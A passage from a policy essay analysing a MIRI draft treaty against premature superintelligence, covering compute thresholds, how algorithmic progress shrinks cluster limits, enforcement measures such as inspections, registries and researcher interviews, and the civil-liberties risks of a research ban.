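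The MIRI team accepts this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They warn that if current trends continue, widely owned consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and call the idea "certainly not morally desirable." They agree that a limit on compute alone would lead to this problem, but think a ban on some AI research could prevent it.

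### Why the draft sets its limit at 16 chips

The MIRI team chose its limit for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100s or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to fit the draft's two training thresholds: 10^22 FLOP for reporting a run and 10^24 for the ban. At half of an H100's top 8-bit speed of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 16 of them perform:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At this speed, the cluster of 16 unmonitored chips reaches the reporting line of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in two years. The MIRI team considers it "somewhat impractical" to reach the banned level this way, but two years is not long for a treaty that might last decades. A patient owner could reach that level with chips that nobody has to declare, even if algorithms never improved.

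A lower limit would leave a wider margin but be harder for inspectors to enforce. The table combines the team's judgments about finding clusters with its calculations of how fast those clusters could train AI models. The last column shows when authorities would register clusters of each size under a staged timetable in the draft's appendix.

| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
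|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Difficult | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | No method proposed | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Investigators would also need different methods for smaller clusters. Satellite images and electricity data help find the largest sites but are no use for a cluster of 100 chips. At that size, the team expects domestic authorities to get more from sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments to owners who hand in their chips. It rates none of its eleven methods as useful for finding a single chip.

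### Threefold progress a year

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The MIRI team uses this figure. To keep the same assurance about what unmonitored chips can produce, governments would have to reduce the limit at the same rate:

limit after t years = 16 ÷ 3^t

The limit would fall to about 5 H100s after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. By then, someone with a little over half an H100 could train the kind of model that took 16 of them at the start.

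If the fastest gaming card of 2025 is 40% as fast as an H100, the limit would shrink to a single card after about 3.4 years. That alone would not let every gamer build a dangerous model, because the card would have to run nonstop for two years, it has less memory than an H100, and the MIRI team set the limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which it expected danger. But a government could no longer preserve the original margin by looking for unusual hardware.

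Chips also get cheaper, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with threefold progress in algorithms, this reduces the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. A capability that first required the $500,000 cluster would require a $33,000 one after two years and an $8,400 one after three. The MIRI draft would ban research into both more efficient AI chips and better algorithms.

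Yearly averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress at once. A similar discovery would, with little warning, require lowering a 16-chip limit to two chips. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, and the United States and China would then have to agree to keep it there. Finding all the clusters that the new limit covered would take much longer.

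### Newer estimates are faster and less certain

More recent estimates mostly point to faster progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho raises his earlier estimate to a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the earlier estimate, the new one includes post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems.

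The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI. Scher sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a set of benchmarks, then measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute that had achieved each score fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

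This table repeats the calculation for the whole range:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year (H100s) | Time until the limit equals one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 5.3 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.6 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 11 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, but even the slowest rate in the table brings the limit down to a gaming card in a little over five years. Critics in 2023 claimed only that a pause of more than a few decades would need a police state. If any of these rates is right and continues, the problem would arrive within years, sooner than they claimed.

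There are good reasons to distrust the higher figures. Scher's results for individual score levels ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, and a commenter argued that such a wide range shows the method is unreliable. Later models may also score well because developers trained them to do well on popular tests. Many of them reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Scher accepted some of these objections but still thought threefold was too low, and the commenter agreed.

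Agreement between the lower estimates is not much better as evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three sources measure different things, even though they all arrive at a rate of roughly threefold or fourfold a year. One of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. Ho also concedes that his 2024 paper assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

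### Do small machines get the same gains?

All these calculations assume that an improvement helps a small cluster as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods, including transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage.

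Most of the other improvements the researchers tested helped about equally at every size, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. For training runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the researchers estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, compared with the factor of 22,000 Ho and colleagues had estimated for the field as a whole. A 20-fold gain in ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would take twelve years to shrink from 16 chips to a gaming card.

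This helps defenders only somewhat, because "small" means very different amounts of computation in the two cases. A single H100 can perform 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, while the 16-H100 cluster in the MIRI draft could perform a million times as much in a week. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to what that cluster does in nine or ten days, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would fall to one gaming card after five years instead of 3.4. Small clusters may not benefit from methods that help only in the very largest runs, but 16 H100s can perform enough computation to benefit from most of the gains in this study.

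The estimate for larger runs is shaky. Ho notes that the team inferred gains at up to 10^23 FLOP from experiments with less than 10^18. The study also leaves out post-training and any new methods since 2023, and the team did not run its own tests of better data.

Data may matter more than algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains since 2019 from newer ways of building models with the gains from newer collections of text. In small-scale tests, better text made the bigger difference, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered little. Good datasets are easy to copy. Anyone with a small cluster can download a public one and would still have it after a ban on research.

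Small developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a bigger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but it doesn't help much with building one that is better than any before it.

### Would a treaty slow the research?

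Defenders can reply that past rates of progress depended on researchers having more computing power to experiment with every year, and that a treaty would take much of that power away. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limiting compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because some methods look unremarkable until someone tries them at a large scale. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also refuse any training run above 10^22 FLOP that used techniques not on an approved list, so nobody could openly test a new method at that scale.

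This would probably slow progress, but it is hard to say how much. The same researchers needed less than 10^18 FLOP per run to see that the advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. A research group could therefore find and publish a promising design without doing anything that inspectors of large facilities would notice.

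For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the draft's main contributors, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. If such a ban slowed progress to 20% a year, the 16-chip limit would take about twenty years to shrink to the equivalent of one gaming card. To enforce the ban, officials would have to check what researchers were working on.

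A ban on research by people would also achieve less if AI systems could do it instead, which Amodei says is starting to happen. Governments would then have to either let the limit shrink or check what people ask their AI models to do.

### Two aims with different deadlines

People who support limits on AI have two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to delay the development of systems much more capable than today's best. The other is to stop a particular capability, such as expert help with biological weapons, from ever spreading to people who would misuse it. Inspecting large facilities works much better for the first aim than for the second.

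With the same algorithms, a developer with 100,000 chips can train a better model than one with 16, so a dangerous new capability is likely to appear first in a large data center. If governments only want to slow the leaders down, inspecting large sites remains useful as long as the best models come from the biggest training runs. The fast rates that Scher measured are also less alarming for this goal, because they show how quickly others catch up after someone has reached a capability. Part of that speed comes from distillation, which requires an existing model to learn from.

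Large sites may also matter after training, because many recent models perform better when they use more computing power on each answer. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. A small group could then have a capable model but be unable to run it at the scale of a big company.

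A cap on training compute would still not hold the frontier in place forever, because better algorithms would let the permitted runs produce more capable models. The trend suggests that the largest runs at the end of 2026 will use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 5,000 times the MIRI limit. The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to make up that difference if a treaty did nothing to slow it.

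| Training limit | Catches up at 3-fold a year | Catches up at 10-fold a year | H100s needed to reach the limit in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 170 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 17,000 |

A strict limit gives governments more time but requires them to find much smaller clusters from the first day. With a loose limit, they could rely on inspecting large sites, but the delay might last only a couple of years. On these numbers, they could get a long delay by inspecting only a few big buildings only if research slowed a great deal, a condition that defenders sometimes leave out.

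The second aim has a different deadline, which depends on when the capability first appeared. Take Grok 4, whose training run would keep about 84,000 H100-equivalents busy for 100 days. This table shows how long after its release in July 2025 the number needed to match its capabilities would fall to each size:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
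| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 4.0 years | 6.1 years |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

Seventeen months have already passed. If the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 falls tenfold a year, a developer would now need only about 3,200, and inspectors might already have difficulty finding them all. Nobody has shown that Grok 4's abilities are dangerous enough to justify such a search, but the same calculation applies to any capability that is. Limiting the development of more advanced models would not stop this decline unless it also slowed the research that reduces the computing power needed for older capabilities.

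Most people who want a capability that already exists would not need to train a model, because they could copy a published one and run it on a few chips. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once a dangerous model is public, inspectors at large data centers can stop people from running it there, but not on their own machines.

The MIRI draft combines the two aims. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so at first it would work by delaying frontier AI development. But it is also meant to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, however cheap building it becomes. If alignment research took thirty years, a treaty that began with inspections of a few hundred data centers would have to either stop most algorithmic progress or eventually require searches for clusters small enough to fit in a bedroom.

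Inspecting only large facilities might be worthwhile even if it were enough for just a few years. The MIRI team thinks a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, although they want to be ready for a much longer one. Governments could use that time to study how to control advanced systems and to develop better ways to verify a treaty. A temporary treaty with a fairly high threshold could achieve such a pause mostly through inspections of large facilities, provided governments were prepared to let it end or negotiate a new one when small clusters became powerful enough to matter.

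Governments might not realize in time that inspecting only large facilities was no longer enough. Barnett argues there is no clear point of no return, because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or say how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore recommends tracking hardware early. That would make a later pause easier to enforce, but governments would still not know when a number of chips too small to be worth tracking had become enough to train a dangerous model.

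## Which measures would reach individual people, and could they spread?

If governments cannot say how many untracked chips are too many, they have a reason to keep searching for smaller clusters, and eventually for the people who might build them. Proposals for enforcing an AI treaty include dozens of measures, ranging in severity from counting machines in a building to monitoring what people do on their own computers, which the MIRI team considers morally undesirable. The harder cases in between mainly concern people who rent computing power and people who do AI research.

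### From data centers to home computers

This table lists eleven measures, ordered roughly by how directly they affect individuals. Its columns use questions drawn from the court rulings on inspections and phone records.

| Measure | Facility or person? | Whom it covers | Suspicion needed? | Homes, devices, messages? | What else officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites | Facility | Owners and staff of data centers | No | Not if inspectors check only chips and training | Trade secrets |
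| Chip registry | Goods | Owners of more than 16 H100s | No | No | Who is expanding |
| Challenge inspections | Facility | Occupants of a suspect site | Yes | Only if the site is a home | Whatever is on the premises |
| Financial investigation | Organization | Suspected buyers | Yes, if officials keep it targeted | Bank records | Business ties, spending |
| Whistleblower rewards | Person | Anyone whom an insider reports | The tip provides it | No | What the informant knows |
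| Auditors inside organizations | Workplace | Staff of selected companies | No | Work devices and messages | Unpublished research |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Person, through a business | Everyone who rents above a limit | No | No, unless companies log the work itself | Who uses AI, and how much |
| Interviews with researchers | Person | Thousands to tens of thousands | No | No | Careers, contacts, opinions |
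| Research ban | Person | Everyone, though checks focus on researchers | Depends on the check | Yes, if officials search computers | Unpublished ideas |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Person | Practically everyone online | No | Yes | Contacts and habits |
| Monitoring home computers | Person | Practically everyone | No | Yes | Almost anything |

The table leaves out who may use the information because the MIRI draft's rules on this are much the same for every measure. A technical body compiles the information for the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. This body must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but a report about a researcher in Toronto could still end up with officials in Beijing.

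Challenge inspections and financial investigations can be intrusive, but officials would direct them at people they already suspect, as police do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve each one. Such a warrant might let officials enter a private house, but it would cover only that house.

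Rahman models financial investigations on money-laundering enforcement, in which officials audit organizations they suspect of hiding purchases. Buying thousands of chips leaves invoices and bank transfers, so investigators can begin with the sellers. The measure would become much more intrusive if investigators instead searched everyone's bank records for small purchases.

Whistleblower programs don't require a government to collect anything in advance. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. According to Scher, it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers but does not promise them money, partly because a government might see rewards as paying its citizens to betray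 it. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, so tips should be investigated before anyone is punished.

Identity checks on cloud customers are the first measure in the table that would cover large numbers of people who aren't suspected of anything. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train certain large AI models. How many people such a rule would cover depends on its threshold. Buying 16 H100s costs about half a million dollars, but renting them costs around $32 an hour. If the rule copied the chip registry's limit, it would soon cover students who rent a big machine for an afternoon.

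Counting total computation would work better. A rule that began at 10^22 FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, would apply only to customers who spent thousands of dollars on one run. Cloud companies already know who pays them, so officials would learn little from a name and an amount, and far more from a log of what each customer ran.

### What MIRI's researchers recommend and reject

In his May 2026 study of distributed training, Rahman rated six measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people not involved in such training.

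| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for undeclared clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
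| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The speed limits would have to make household connections far slower than they are today, which Rahman considers politically unpalatable. He also doubts that monitoring traffic would reveal much, because most of it is encrypted and providers would have to look for signs of training in how much data people send and where it goes.

The MIRI draft already includes the recommended memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster. Ordinary research workstations and a standard eight-chip server fall well below it. Rahman also favors conventional intelligence work but did not rate it.

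These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has tested them in practice. A burden rating of "medium" seems too low for traffic monitoring, because a system that recorded how much data everyone sends, and to whom, would resemble the phone-data retention that the EU's Court of Justice struck down. The rating reflects inconvenience to the public better than it reflects the risk that a government would misuse the data.

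Still, the measure that would cover every internet user was rated least effective for finding distributed training, which weakens the common assumption that the most intrusive measures would work best. A government that followed these ratings would have no reason to start monitoring ordinary traffic. The study covers only training on hidden hardware, and AI research is harder to detect than training.

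### What the research ban would forbid

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers new training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or far cheaper to develop, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). It also covers distributed and decentralized training, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them.

Officials would classify this research as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled research if officials monitored and reviewed it. Banned research would be illegal in every member country, and governments could not support it or share the results. The draft explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

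A broader version appears as *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It restricts even small improvements to frontier methods that make models more capable or AI more efficient. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, so a lecture at a public university could put a country in breach.

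Suppose a graduate student finds a way to train language models with 5% less compute. The broader version would restrict this work. The November 2025 draft probably wouldn't, because 5% is not a dramatic saving. But twenty such improvements, compounded, would cut compute by 64%, so officials who started with the narrower definition would come under pressure to widen it.

In both versions, a Research Controls division with representatives from the member countries would interpret the categories and could change them.

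### How officials would check on researchers

Inspecting hardware is not enough to enforce this ban. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that owners could leave undeclared, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold for reporting a training run. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers who wanted to push the frontier would eventually need more chips. They would then be easier to notice than during their early work.

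This is why enforcement would involve monitoring people. Scher lists 28 ways to gain confidence that countries are keeping a research ban, and only five involve checking how declared chips are used. The MIRI draft lists three main methods. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in neighboring fields, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Officials would track where these people work. Auditors from the two countries would also work inside selected organizations, such as former AI developers.

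The version on the book's website goes further. *Article IX* would let officials monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts." MIRI's first draft contained the same words, but a corrected version leaves out whereabouts. The change is important because the US Supreme Court has said police generally need a warrant to obtain a record of someone's movements, and most of the researchers would be under no suspicion. Recording their employers would be similar to what a medical licensing board does with doctors.

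Governments could also keep in touch with researchers by helping them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries set up a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. The MIRI draft cites this center as a precedent. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty might accept a similar arrangement more readily than surveillance.

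The size of the task depends on who counts as an AI researcher. The table uses the MIRI team's rough estimates. For the last column, suppose that each person has one interview a year, that it takes two officials a full day, and that an official works 220 days a year.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 45 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 640 |
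| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About a million | 9,100 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 91,000 for every 10 million people |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter. An agency about the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could interview that many. The interviews would be intrusive for those people, but they would not be surveillance of the general public. If so many people acquired the necessary skills that officials had to cover the number in the table's bottom row, the interviewers alone would outnumber most countries' police forces.

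Some of the other methods in the catalog are harsher. Employers might have to install monitoring software on work computers, or have staff work in secure rooms without their phones. Researchers might register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. Scher also includes sting operations and lie detectors. He acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

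Using lie-detection tests to decide whose computers to search could harm many innocent people. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of people who tell the truth. It would flag 24 violators and about 3,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Investigators who then searched every flagged researcher's computer would have little reason to suspect any one of them.

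Scher does not recommend using all 28 methods and warns that some may prove undesirable. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would be best for finding secret projects. For organizations that have declared themselves, he prefers AI programs that screen code and report only possible violations, with people stepping in when needed. This would reveal less information to human inspectors, but governments would have to be confident that the programs worked and that nobody had changed what they looked for.

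Much of the ban's effect might not depend on surveillance. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to at most 12%. However, progress may not slow in proportion to effort, and he calls the estimate speculative.

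The penalties might be severe. Scher mentions prison sentences, and a note to *Article IX* suggests that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

AI systems may also take over much of the research. Scher observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is reasonable when an AI program works by itself, but less so when monitoring the program means reading a person's instructions to it.

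### Free speech and free inquiry

A research ban limits what people may discover and tell each other, so comparing it to factory inspection does not justify it. The MIRI team concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argues that this case is an exception.

Supporters can point to nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret," meaning the law treats it as classified from the start, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government documents. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

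Cryptography is a closer parallel because it also consists of mathematics and code with many civilian uses. Under a 1951 law, the government can order patent applications kept secret on national security grounds, and it has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography, according to *Article VIII*. But in the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech. The full court withdrew that opinion so it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules.

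Neither episode shows whether an American court would uphold a ban on AI research. A hydrogen bomb has practically no civilian use, whereas a cheaper way to train models could help a hospital as much as a weapons program. Requiring government approval before publication is also the kind of restriction American courts are most reluctant to accept. Congress could find it much easier to ban large training runs, which are acts, than papers about them.

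The ban could also discourage legal research. Scher acknowledges that it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead. A scientist who faces prison for misjudging this, and whose colleagues could earn a reward for reporting it, has good reason to avoid even legal work that is close to what is banned. Safety research would suffer too, because studying how a model works can reveal how to improve it.

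The treaty could also hinder criticism of itself. The draft restricts work on distributed training, partly because such work could undermine verification. Rahman simulated distributed training to find gaps in the draft. Under the treaty, anyone repeating that study might need permission from the body whose methods it tested. An exemption for independent research on verification would reduce this problem, although officials would still have to decide who qualified.

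The best argument for the ban is that it protects people outside the field from surveillance. Without it, governments might eventually have to choose between accepting the danger and monitoring hundreds of millions of ordinary computers. The ban would instead put the burden on tens of thousands of researchers. If it worked and the group stayed small, everyone else would be considerably better off. That would not make the burden fair to the researchers, who would lose part of their freedom because of what their field might produce.

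### Who could tighten the limits

Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can use the 30-day emergency power to change the training thresholds, the limit for undeclared clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. A research group's project could therefore become illegal or start to require approval overnight. The Executive Council can dismiss the Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once.

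For less urgent matters, the technical body can revise most definitions, but either the United States or China can veto a revision. The council's decisions require both countries to agree. These rules are a substantial safeguard against either country using the treaty to hold back the other.

But the veto also makes limits hard to loosen. Suppose the technical body lowers the limit for undeclared clusters from 16 chips to 8, a figure the MIRI team mentions as a possibility, and neither Washington nor Beijing objects. Either government could later block a return to 16, even if everyone else wanted it. The MIRI team regards this as an advantage because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. However, a small laboratory with 12 chips could remain subject to the lower limit permanently, even after the fear that prompted it had passed.

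Other countries would have little influence. They could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and any amendment it approved would apply to every member. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could face sanctions and, as a last resort, military attack. These terms might be necessary to prevent a race, but they would make it very hard for citizens of a smaller country to leave the treaty by voting.

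The MIRI team also discusses two stronger versions of remote shutdown that the draft does not require. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's machines. Or every new AI chip could need a license that several governments would have to keep renewing.

Chips with a switch keep running until a government acts, while chips with a license stop unless governments continue to agree. Under a license, a diplomatic quarrel could therefore shut down hospitals' AI services without anyone deciding to do so. Neither design collects information about individuals, but both would give a few governments control over tools that more than a billion people use, and privacy protections cannot address that part of the critics' case.

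### Would a narrow system stay narrow?

Some expansion of coverage is part of the design. The draft text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) says that its limits on training "will need to be lowered over time" as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring more companies, laboratories and cloud customers under the treaty, even if the inspectors' methods never changed.

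Governments can also expand a power by reinterpreting it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. The law didn't mention collecting everyone's records, but from 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that the phone records of millions of people under no suspicion were relevant to such investigations. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. An AI treaty that calls for "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales leaves similar room for interpretation.

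Two provisions in the MIRI draft could widen in this way. One lets members verify compliance with "national technical means," a term that arms control treaties have long used for satellites and other remote sensors. The draft's definition also includes cyber operations and signals intelligence (intercepting communications), and members must not interfere with verification. The draft doesn't require anyone to spy, and intelligence agencies would probably watch foreign AI projects without a treaty. But the provision would give them a new justification for interception programs that can sweep in ordinary people's messages.

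The other provision, in an appendix on finding existing chips, would require AI chips that receive security or performance updates to also receive location tracking, starting on the first day of the agreement. The MIRI team expects this to help mainly with private owners and small clusters, and lists no use for it in finding single chips. The draft's list of AI chips includes graphics processors in general, but its definition is unfinished, so it is unclear whether the provision would reach gaming computers. Once the tracking software existed, a government that wanted to track home computers would need only to broaden the definition.

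Critics argue that these possibilities are especially dangerous when democracies are weakening. Whoever ran the system would control a resource on which much of the economy depends, and could use that control to make their own rule permanent. Some critics still accept export controls and identity checks for cloud customers. They object that stricter controls bring larger risks of abuse, which supporters must weigh against the danger from AI.

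The MIRI team agrees that governments could abuse parts of its plan, including the centralization of AI hardware, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use the checks on researchers for political repression or excessive surveillance. But the MIRI team argues that unrestricted AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivaled power.

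To prevent abuse, the team suggests shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Shared control would help when the United States and China disagreed. It would do much less for citizens if both governments wanted more surveillance, and both have run very large surveillance programs. Narrow powers are hard to guarantee when officials can change which research is restricted. Transparency would also be limited, because the technical body would keep the details of its tests on AI models secret unless the Director-General decided that releasing them might reduce the risk of human extinction.

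The draft's dispute procedure is for governments. If China accused the United States of a violation, the US government would have five days to explain itself. A researcher wrongly accused by officials, or a company whose chips were taken by mistake, would have to rely on a national court, and some member countries lack independent courts.

Negotiators could make the treaty safer by writing a few limits into its main text, where the Director-General could not change them. The limits could forbid monitoring home computers and general internet traffic, require an independent judge to approve searches, and bar police and tax authorities from using what inspectors find. None of this would interfere with the registry, whistleblower programs or inspections that Rahman recommends. The United States and China could still remove these limits by amending the treaty, but they would have to do it openly.

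Whether to set an expiry date is a harder choice. The draft has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years, at which the council can keep everything as it is. The MIRI team wants to be ready for a halt that lasts decades. A thirty-year treaty would span seven or eight US presidential terms, and every new administration would inherit the registry, the lists of researchers and any shutdown switches. If the powers instead lapsed unless governments renewed them every five years, officials would regularly have to justify them in public. But any country that expected to gain from a race could then end the treaty by declining to renew it. Negotiators might make the rules for inspecting large facilities permanent and have the measures aimed at individuals expire automatically.
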